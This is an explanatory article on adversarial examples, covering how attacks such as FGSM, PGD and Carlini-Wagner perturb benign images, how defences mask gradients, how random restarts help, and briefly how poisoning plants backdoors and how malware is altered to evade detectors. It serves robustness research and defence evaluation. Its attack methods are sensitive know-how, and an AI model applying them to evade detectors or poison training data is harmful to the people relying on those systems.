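# Adversarial examples built from benign inputs: how the starting point affects the attack, and their use in poisoning training data

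## What does it mean to start an attack from a benign input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels so that the classifier puts it in another class, though a person would hardly notice the difference. The original photograph is a benign input, meaning one that nobody has tampered with.

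Adversarial examples predate modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces their use against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could compute such examples by applying standard optimisation methods to the attacker's goal. Szegedy and colleagues worked on deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". Biggio, Corona and colleagues worked on simpler classifiers and tried the method on malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013).

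### Scores, loss, gradient and boundary

An image classifier is a function that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "tiger cat", "dalmatian" and "bus". Its input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Neural networks usually convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The scores depend on the input and on the network's weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

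Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct class. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For a photograph of a tiger cat, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

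The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. If the rate is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner explain that the simplest gradient attack determines whether to raise or lower each pixel value, then shifts all of them at once. Finding the gradient takes little computation because backpropagation, the procedure that produces the gradients for training, can produce this one too.

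The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For two classes, Biggio and colleagues define it using a single score g(x). The classifier outputs "malicious" when g(x) is zero or more and "legitimate" when it is negative, so the boundary lies where g(x) = 0. With many classes, the "tiger cat" region ends where another class's score equals the "tiger cat" score. If someone fades a photograph of a tiger cat into one of a dalmatian in tiny steps, and the classifier labels both originals correctly, the predicted class must change somewhere along the way. The mixture where it changes is a boundary point.

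An attacker can look for the smallest change that crosses that boundary, or set a limit on the change and maximize the loss within it. Biggio and colleagues prefer the second approach, because a defender can undo an attack that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

### Base input, allowed changes, wrong output

To build an adversarial example, an attacker starts from a particular benign input x, called the base input, and adds a perturbation δ chosen from a set of allowed changes. The output for x + δ must then be wrong in the way the attacker wants. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) write the limit on the perturbation as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. They write the condition on the output in terms of f, which gives the predicted class. An untargeted attack accepts any class other than the correct class y, so it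 needs f(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack needs one chosen class t, so f(x + δ) = t.

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation δ. Two norms are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no value has changed by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

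A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 before passing the image to the network. Each value can therefore shift by up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Lowering a red value of 3 by eight levels would give −5, which is outside the valid range. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), attackers in practice clip such values back into the range. All the values in the image can change at once, each by its own amount.

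An ℓ2 budget, by contrast, is shared across all the pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change only one value by 127 levels, or change every value by a little over two levels. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an argument for why eight levels, or fewer, can be enough. It uses a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum changes by εmn. The ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the output grows with n. In the paper's example, a budget of 0.007 changed how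 GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, classified a photograph of a panda. On that network's scale, 0.007 matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

The right budget depends on the data. For MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits that are almost pure black and white, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, since people can still read the digits after such a change. A norm only approximates what people notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the ℓ∞ ball throughout *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* but leave fuller notions of visual similarity to future work.

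Once the norm and the budget are fixed, researchers can report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and the attack succeeds on 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 50%. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model, because an attack can fail even when the ball contains an adversarial example. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, blame weak attacks for premature claims that networks were robust. The starting point matters because it can affect whether the search finds an adversarial example that exists.

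### What the attacker can observe

The choice of starting point depends on what the attacker can learn about the target classifier, the model whose output the attack is meant to change. An attacker with white-box access knows everything, including the weights, and can compute the gradient directly. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, but it serves to test a system against the worst case.

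With score-based access, the attacker can submit images and read the class scores but cannot look inside the model. If the probability of "tiger cat" drops from 0.91 to 0.90 after a small change to the image, the change was in a useful direction. With enough of these comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient.

A label-only attacker sees only the class the model predicts. Almost every small change to the cat photograph leaves the label as "tiger cat", so the attacker cannot tell which changes are useful. The label begins to vary only near the decision boundary.

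In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and submits them to the target, where they often work too. Zheng and colleagues limit this category to attacks that never query the target, but Biggio and colleagues had already considered an attacker who queries the target to label the substitute's training data.

Terminology also varies. Many researchers call label-only attacks "decision-based" or "hard-label". *ADBA* (2024), a paper on one such attack, uses both "soft-label" and "gray-box" to mean "score-based". The NIST taxonomy instead uses "gray-box" when the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, such as a network's architecture but not its weights.

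### Three things called the starting point

The "starting point" of an attack can mean different things, as an example from Brendel and colleagues shows. They took a photograph of a tiger cat and looked for the closest image to it that a network would label as a dalmatian.

The cat photograph is the base input, at the centre of the ball, and the attacker measures every distance from it. A different photograph of the same cat would pose a different problem, perhaps an easier one. Biggio and colleagues call the base input the "initial attack point". In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues use the idea in the same sense and ask who chooses the starting point. In the standard setting, nobody does. The attacker receives an ordinary image drawn from the data and may make only changes that people cannot detect. Under looser rules, the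 attacker may submit any image with the required content, such as a picture of any cat.

The initial perturbation is the value of δ from which the search begins. If it is zero, the search begins at the unaltered photograph. The attacker can instead add a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to each value and begin from the resulting picture, which is a faintly grainy version of the same cat. The base input and the ball stay the same. Running the search again from another initial perturbation is called a restart. Mądry and colleagues use "starting points" to mean initial perturbations. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps to increase the loss while staying inside the ball, from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images.

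The remaining sense applies to label-only attacks. In an example from Brendel and colleagues, the Boundary Attack starts from a photograph of a dalmatian, which differs from the cat image by far more than any small budget allows, and moves it towards the cat while keeping the network's label as "dalmatian". After about 10,000 queries, the picture looked like the cat, with no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it a dalmatian. An untargeted attack starts from random noise instead, and draws new noise if the network gives it the same label as the base image.

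Researchers call such a starting image "misclassified" or "adversarial", even though the network may have classified it correctly. If an attack starts from a photograph of a dalmatian and moves towards a photograph of a cat, the label "dalmatian" is correct for the starting image and wrong only for the cat. Brendel and colleagues also call the cat photograph the "target image", although the target class is "dalmatian".

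A network's initial weights, the random numbers its weights hold before training, are separate from the starting point of an attack. They affect which model training produces. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier five times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and other random choices in training. Four of the resulting models had an error rate of 0.77%, and the fifth had an error rate of 0.83%. An attack on a finished model begins after training, when the weights no longer change.

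### Attacks at test time and attacks on training data

The attacks described so far don't change the model. The NIST taxonomy classifies them as evasion attacks and places them in the deployment stage. Poisoning happens earlier, in the training stage. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data so that a model trained on it differs from one trained on clean data.

A poisoner can use the same kind of perturbation within the same budget, but can't check at once whether it succeeds, as an evasion attacker with access to the target can. The poisoner computes the perturbations against one network, the crafting model, before somebody else trains another, the victim model, on the altered data. The poisoner may aim to lower accuracy on all clean inputs (an availability poison), change the prediction for a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model output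 a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern is present. If the labels of the altered images still look right to a person, the images are called clean-label poisons.

Defenders also put adversarial examples into training data. In adversarial training, they recompute the examples against the current model at every step and label them correctly, so that the model learns to withstand them.

### "Benign" in malware detection

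Security researchers use "benign" to mean harmless. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) describes a detector for Windows programs that outputs 1 for malicious software and 0 for benign software. Ransomware that nobody has disguised is malware, but it is also benign in the sense used for images, because it is an untampered input. An attacker who takes ransomware that the detector flags and alters it until the detector outputs 0 has started from an untampered but harmful file.

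Kozák and Jureček also reverse the attack by altering harmless programs until the detector flags them. They call the results benign adversarial examples because the programs remain harmless. Such files cause false alarms and can get legitimate software blocked. In the experiments, these files did more damage than altered malware when the attacker placed them in the training data.

Programs tolerate noise less well than photographs do. Altered malware has to keep its malicious function, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), so the attacker looks for places where changes won't break the program. One method that Kozák and Jureček tested adds random bytes in unused space between sections of the file or at its end, and then adjusts only those bytes. Biggio and colleagues rule out removing any content from PDF files.

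Many label-only attacks on malware detectors, which use only the detector's verdict, start from the original malicious file and modify it until the verdict changes. They don't need to start from a file the detector already labels benign and work back toward the original, because a program can change a great deal as long as it still runs.

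## How is an adversarial example computed from a benign input?

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can treat the search as an optimisation problem. For the highest loss within a budget, the problem is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every value i.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. For the smallest change that produces a target class t, the problem is to

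minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1.

An untargeted attack replaces the condition on the label with f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the smallest-change problem for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The condition on the label is hard for an optimiser to handle because the label jumps from one class to another, with no slope to follow. They replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t), trying different values of the constant c. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser. It would find the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss generally isn't, so the result is an approximation.

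An attacker can also use a fixed-budget attack to estimate the smallest change that would succeed. The attacker runs the attack at smaller and smaller budgets until it fails, and takes the last budget at which it succeeded as the estimate.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was slow. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient. It treats the loss near the base input as if it were linear:

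L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x. An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Putting these together gives

δ = ε · sign(g).

If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel. An ℓ2 constraint instead limits the combined size of the changes, so the best perturbation points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and moves pixels with larger gradients further.

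Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on undefended models. On MNIST digits with a budget of 0.25, a classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### A linear case worked through

Suppose a classifier takes three input values, a, b and c, and computes the score 2a − b + c. It labels the input "positive" if the score exceeds 0 and "negative" otherwise. The input (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the classifier labels it "positive".

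To change the label, the attacker has to lower the score, which means lowering a, raising b and lowering c. With ε = 0.1, the sign step adds (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and produces the input (0.1, 0.6, 0.2). Its score is 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the label is now "negative".

With a budget of ε, the step lowers the score by ε(2 + 1 + 1) = 4ε. A budget of 0.05 brings the score to exactly 0, and any larger budget can bring it below 0. The direction of the perturbation matters a lot at small budgets. With ε = 0.06, the allowed perturbations form a box with eight corners, and only one corner, the one FGSM produces, changes the label.

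The usual loss for such a two-class model is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) when "positive" is correct and s is the score. The step raises it from about 0.60 to about 0.80. This loss is a curved function of the score, but it always rises as the score falls, so its gradient has the same signs at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is therefore exact for this kind of model, called logistic regression. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after a sign step of 0.25.

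The attack can also take several smaller steps of 0.05 and start elsewhere in the box, for example at δ = (0.07, −0.04, 0.10). Each step lowers the first and third values by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, and the attacker then clips each value to between −0.1 and 0.1. The perturbation moves to (0.02, 0.01, 0.05), then (−0.03, 0.06, 0), then (−0.08, 0.10, −0.05), and finally (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10), the same corner that FGSM reached from zero. Any other start in the box also ends there if the steps add up to at least 0.2, the full width of the box.

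For a linear score, the initial perturbation makes no difference to the final result. It can matter only if the loss surface is curved enough for some component of the gradient to change sign inside the box of allowed perturbations. For example, with one pixel and a budget of 0.1, the loss might have a small peak at δ = 0.01, a dip at δ = −0.01, and a steady climb from there to a much higher value at δ = −0.1. An attack that starts from zero moves right and hovers around the small peak, while one that starts from −0.03 moves left and reaches the much higher value.

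Real networks are curved in this sense, or made of linear pieces with bends between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks of the second kind and located the points along a line where one piece meets the next. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the piece changed more often in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. FGSM can still work under those conditions, since it uses only the signs of the gradient and doesn't need all of them to be right.

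### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can recompute it after a short step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats a small FGSM step and brings the image back within the budget each time. PGD is the same procedure, though Mądry and colleagues usually started it at a random point. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) therefore implements the basic iterative method as ℓ∞ PGD without random initialisation. The "descent" in PGD comes from the convention in optimisation of minimising a function, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

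With T steps of size α, the ℓ∞ attack runs as follows.

1. Initialise: set δ to zero, or to a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take the gradient g of the loss at the current image, x + δ.
3. Step: replace δ with δ + α · sign(g).
4. Project: change any δᵢ above ε to ε, and any below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip: if any value of x + δ is below 0 or above 1, move it to the nearer limit and adjust δ to match.
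6. Compare the new point with the best one so far, and keep the better of the two.
7. Return to step 2 until the attack has taken T steps, then output the best point.

For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually takes a step of length α along the gradient, then projects by shrinking δ to length ε if it is longer. Clipping afterwards can't make δ longer than ε, because it only moves pixel values back towards the base input.

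Kurakin and colleagues compared attacks that take one gradient step with attacks that take many, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved their network's accuracy even at a budget of two levels out of 255, and raising the budget then made little difference until it reached 32 levels. This is consistent with the gradient being reliable only near the base input, so that a longer step in the same direction gains little. The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels, and its perturbations damaged the visible content less.

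The number of steps in an attack also affects measurements of robustness. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of eight levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

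### Step size and stopping

If the steps are too small, the search stops short of the edge of the box, and if they are too large, it jumps back and forth over good points. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, so a budget of eight levels meant ten steps. They chose this rule by rough judgement, to reach the edge of the box with a manageable amount of computation. Mądry and colleagues used steps of two levels at the same budget. Seven such steps cover fourteen levels, enough to go from the centre of the box to its edge but not quite enough to cross its full width of sixteen.

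*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tracked the attack step by step on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy was 65.5% after one step, 52.8% after two and 46.7% after three, then fell slowly to 43.2% after seven. By then, 86.9% of the values in the perturbation had reached the edge of the allowed range.

Yang and colleagues asked why PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which discards information about size. When they stepped along the raw gradient instead, only 59.1% of the perturbation values reached the edge of the allowed range, many pixels stayed near zero, and robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 44.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the sign version started at a random point and the raw version at zero, though they report that the start did not affect the share of values at the edge. They partly attribute the raw gradient's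 results to projection, which reduces the differences in size that the raw gradient supplies. In their version of the attack, the attacker keeps an unprojected copy of the perturbation and projects it only to compute the next gradient. This lowered robust accuracy to 42.9%, slightly below the result for ordinary PGD.

An attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, if one error is enough, or continue until the loss levels off. To check whether it has levelled off, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, suggest recording the best loss found so far at every step and treating the attack as unfinished if the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement. They cite two defences whose original evaluations used only seven and ten steps of PGD and overestimated robustness.

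They also found a more basic mistake in the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The PGD code returned the last point of the search instead of the best one. If the search crossed into a wrong class at iteration 12 but was back in the correct class by iteration 40, the software reported that the attack had failed, and the model looked more robust than it was. Step 6 in the list above fixes this.

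### Targeted and untargeted losses

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class y. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class t, so the step changes sign and δ becomes δ − α · sign(g), where g is now the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, t). Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many similar classes, and an untargeted attack often only changes the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the clean image, which produces errors such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, also describes a one-step version and reports that the iterative version made the network misclassify more than 99% of the images.

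Cross-entropy is an imperfect proxy for the attacker's goal of changing the label. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The loss is about 0.92, and the predicted label is correct. If the network instead gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, the loss is lower, about 0.80, but the predicted label is wrong. PGD should therefore choose its "best" point from those that change the label, if it has found any.

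Many attacks use a margin instead. They work with the logits Z, the raw scores a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. For a targeted attack, the margin is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class:

max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ).

The attacker minimises this quantity, and the network outputs t once the quantity falls below zero. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces t with y and maximises the quantity instead.

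### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

In the linear example, a formula gives the smallest ℓ2 change. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector (2, −1, 1), so the perturbation is about (−0.067, +0.033, −0.033), with a length of 0.082. DeepFool, an attack from 2015, applies this formula to neural networks. According to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), DeepFool projects the input onto the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the network, and repeats this step because the approximation is imperfect. DeepFool cannot target a chosen class.

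Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty approach of 2013 and tested which version of it works best. Their ℓ2 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin, −κ),

where the margin is the targeted one above. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the network outputs the target class, and the optimiser spends its remaining effort on making the perturbation smaller. A larger κ asks for a more confident error. To keep pixels in the valid range, they write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimiser change w freely.

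The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, because the objective was lower when the image stayed unchanged. Above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary, because the first steps moved directly towards changing the label. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of objectives they tried 20 values of c for each attack and ran up to 10,000 gradient steps on each, which made the method slow. They also ran the search from several random points near the original image, in case one run got stuck.

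The choice of objective made up to a threefold difference in the quality of the results, and cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended, did worst. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 1.36 when given the easiest target class for each image, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, which was allowed to find any wrong class. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried, but the changes may not have been the smallest possible, because the search can miss a closer adversarial example.

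### When the gradient at the clean image is no use

All these methods depend on the gradient, and the clean image can be a bad place to compute it. One reason is that the loss can saturate there. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, small changes to the image hardly alter the probabilities, so the loss is nearly flat. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the average gradient of the cross-entropy objective was about 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is roughly half a million times larger. As a result, no single value of the constant c suits both the clean image and the adversarial example.

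PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work when the gradient is small, but it cannot move when the gradient is exactly zero. This happened with defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender divides the network's logits by a constant such as 100 during training, but not when the network is in use. Training compensates by making the logits about 100 times larger. Suppose that without the defence, the correct class's logit would lead the runner-up's by 10, giving the runner-up a probability of about 0.00005. With the defence, the lead grows to about 1,000 and the runner-up's probability falls to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

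Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly, so the rounding does not affect it. It succeeded on every image against distilled networks, and the average ℓ2 distance for a random target on MNIST rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. Dividing the logits by 100 again should have made FGSM work as well, but it didn't, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Distillation is an instance of gradient masking, where a model lacks useful gradients for an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. This can happen even when the gradient is not small. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an ImageNet network already trained by its developers on one-step adversarial examples. Its average gradient at clean images was larger than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there pointed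 in a poor direction for the rest of the box. To measure this, they compared the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. Training had made the one-step attack worse at finding adversarial examples without removing them, and examples computed on other, undefended networks still fooled the model.

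Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven depended on gradients that the defence itself had spoiled, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

- A defence may include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the operation as normal to get the output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can simply be "leave the value unchanged".
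- A defence may alter the image at random before classifying it, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A defence may run a long loop of computations, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable that bypasses the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attack with access to the weights should do at least as well as one without. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. If random sampling inside the box finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, then PGD has failed on that model. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust, because they may not detect every form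 of masking.

Masking can also arise without any of these obvious causes. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in models where gradients pass normally through every stage. It also describes a randomised ensemble of different models that kept close to 65% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts, because the attack did not average over the randomness.

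FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all date from 2014 to 2017. Later evaluators kept PGD in larger test suites such as AutoAttack (2020), which combines four attacks, two of them variants of PGD. They still had to look for masking by hand. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (November 2024) plotted a recent defence's loss on a two-dimensional slice of image space, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Two existing tests for masking would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was unreliable. This evidence covers practice only up to late 2024, so it does not establish which attacks evaluators prefer in 2025 and 2026.

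## Does a random starting point make a gradient attack stronger?

If the gradient at the clean image points in a poor direction, the attacker can start the search elsewhere in the ball, usually from a random perturbation. An attacker with more computing time can repeat the attack from several random starting points. How much random starts help depends on the shape of the loss around the image. In published tests, their effect ranges from almost no improvement to breaking a defence.

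### Basins of attraction

The initial perturbation determines where PGD ends up once the model, image, step size and number of steps are fixed. The basin of attraction of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which the attack reaches it.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this idea to explain how often PGD succeeds. The attack finds an adversarial example only if it starts in the basin of one. If the attacker draws the start uniformly from the allowed region, the chance of success is therefore p, the share of the region that these basins cover. With n independent starts, the attack fails only if all of them miss, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one start succeeds is

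1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In a hypothetical example, an image has one pixel, and the perturbation, measured in units of the budget, runs from −1 to 1. With two classes, the classifier gets the image wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls linearly from 0.6 at −1 to 0.1 at 0.2, then rises linearly to 0.9 at 1. It passes 0.69 at about 0.79, so adversarial examples exist only between 0.79 and 1.

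At zero, the loss rises towards the left. An attack that starts there moves left until it reaches −1, where the loss is 0.6 and the label is still correct. Running it again gives the same result. An attack that starts anywhere above 0.2 moves right and succeeds. That stretch is 0.8 long, out of a total of 2, so p = 0.4. One uniform random start succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of four succeeds 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), and at least one of ten succeeds 99.4% of the time. Adversarial examples fill only about 10% of the interval, so random guessing without the gradient would succeed much less often.

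If the low point of the loss were at −0.2 instead of 0.2, a start from zero would always succeed and one random start would succeed only 60% of the time. A single random start can therefore be weaker than a start from zero, but it has the advantage that the attacker can try again from a different random point.

When p is small, the attacker needs many random starts. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs six starts if p is 40%, about 300 if p is 1%, and about 3,000 if p is 0.1%. A few failures are also weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. If the basins cover 14% of the ball, 20 random starts all miss them about 5% of the time.

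The formula applies to one image at a time, and p varies between images. Suppose two models both have 50% robust accuracy under one random start, so they are indistinguishable with one run per image. In model A, p is 0.5 for every image, so ten starts would reduce robust accuracy to about 0.1%. In model B, p is 1 for half the images and 0 for the rest, so restarts would change nothing.

Tjeng and colleagues could check PGD's results because they had an exact method for small networks made of linear pieces. They wrote each network as a set of linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables to record which piece is in use. Given enough time, a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that the ball contains none.

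On one MNIST network trained for a budget of 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test images, while errors were possible on 4.38%. On a network with the same architecture, trained and tested at a budget of 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of the images, missing about a fifth of the 48.98% on which errors were possible.

Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example. PGD with one random start did very well when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the budget. They had expected this, because an adversarial example close to the edge of the ball probably has a small basin. They didn't measure p for individual images, which would have taken many restarts each. They also point out that a network could appear robust to PGD if its training pushed adversarial examples close to the edge of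 the ball without removing them.

### One run, from zero or from a random point

Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 43.27% from a zero start and 43.2% from a random start, a difference of about seven images on the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set.

Their two attacks that step along the raw gradient did slightly better when started from zero, by 0.16 and 0.03 percentage points. The comparison covers a single network and doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so differences this small may be noise. On this network, the choice of starting point hardly affects the measured robustness.

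A single random start matters more when an attack takes only one gradient step, because the attack cannot correct a bad direction later. Tramèr and colleagues therefore put a small random step before FGSM, to move away from the area around the clean image where the loss curves sharply before computing the gradient. Random starts are also used in training against one-step attacks, which a later section covers.

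### A hundred thousand starts per image

Mądry and colleagues tested whether repeated random starts would find much stronger adversarial examples. They ran PGD on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, starting from 100,000 uniformly random points around an image and continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They published the results for five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For each image and network, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, but the runs ended at points that were far apart. The typical distance between two endpoints was close to that expected between two random points in the ball, and the angle between their perturbations was close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

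The loss surface around these images therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, so one starting point is about as good as another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks based only on gradients wouldn't reach much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

They acknowledge that isolated peaks with a much higher loss may still exist. By the restart formula, 100,000 starts would almost certainly have found such a peak if its basin covered one ten-thousandth of the ball, but would have missed it 90% of the time if the basin covered one millionth. Regions that small are common when an image has hundreds or thousands of values. Restricting just 20 pixel values to half their allowed range leaves about a millionth of the box.

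Similar losses can also lead to different labels. If all the final losses for an image are close to the point where the predicted class changes, some starts will succeed and others will fail. The experiment covered only ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show what happens with other defences.

### Logit pairing

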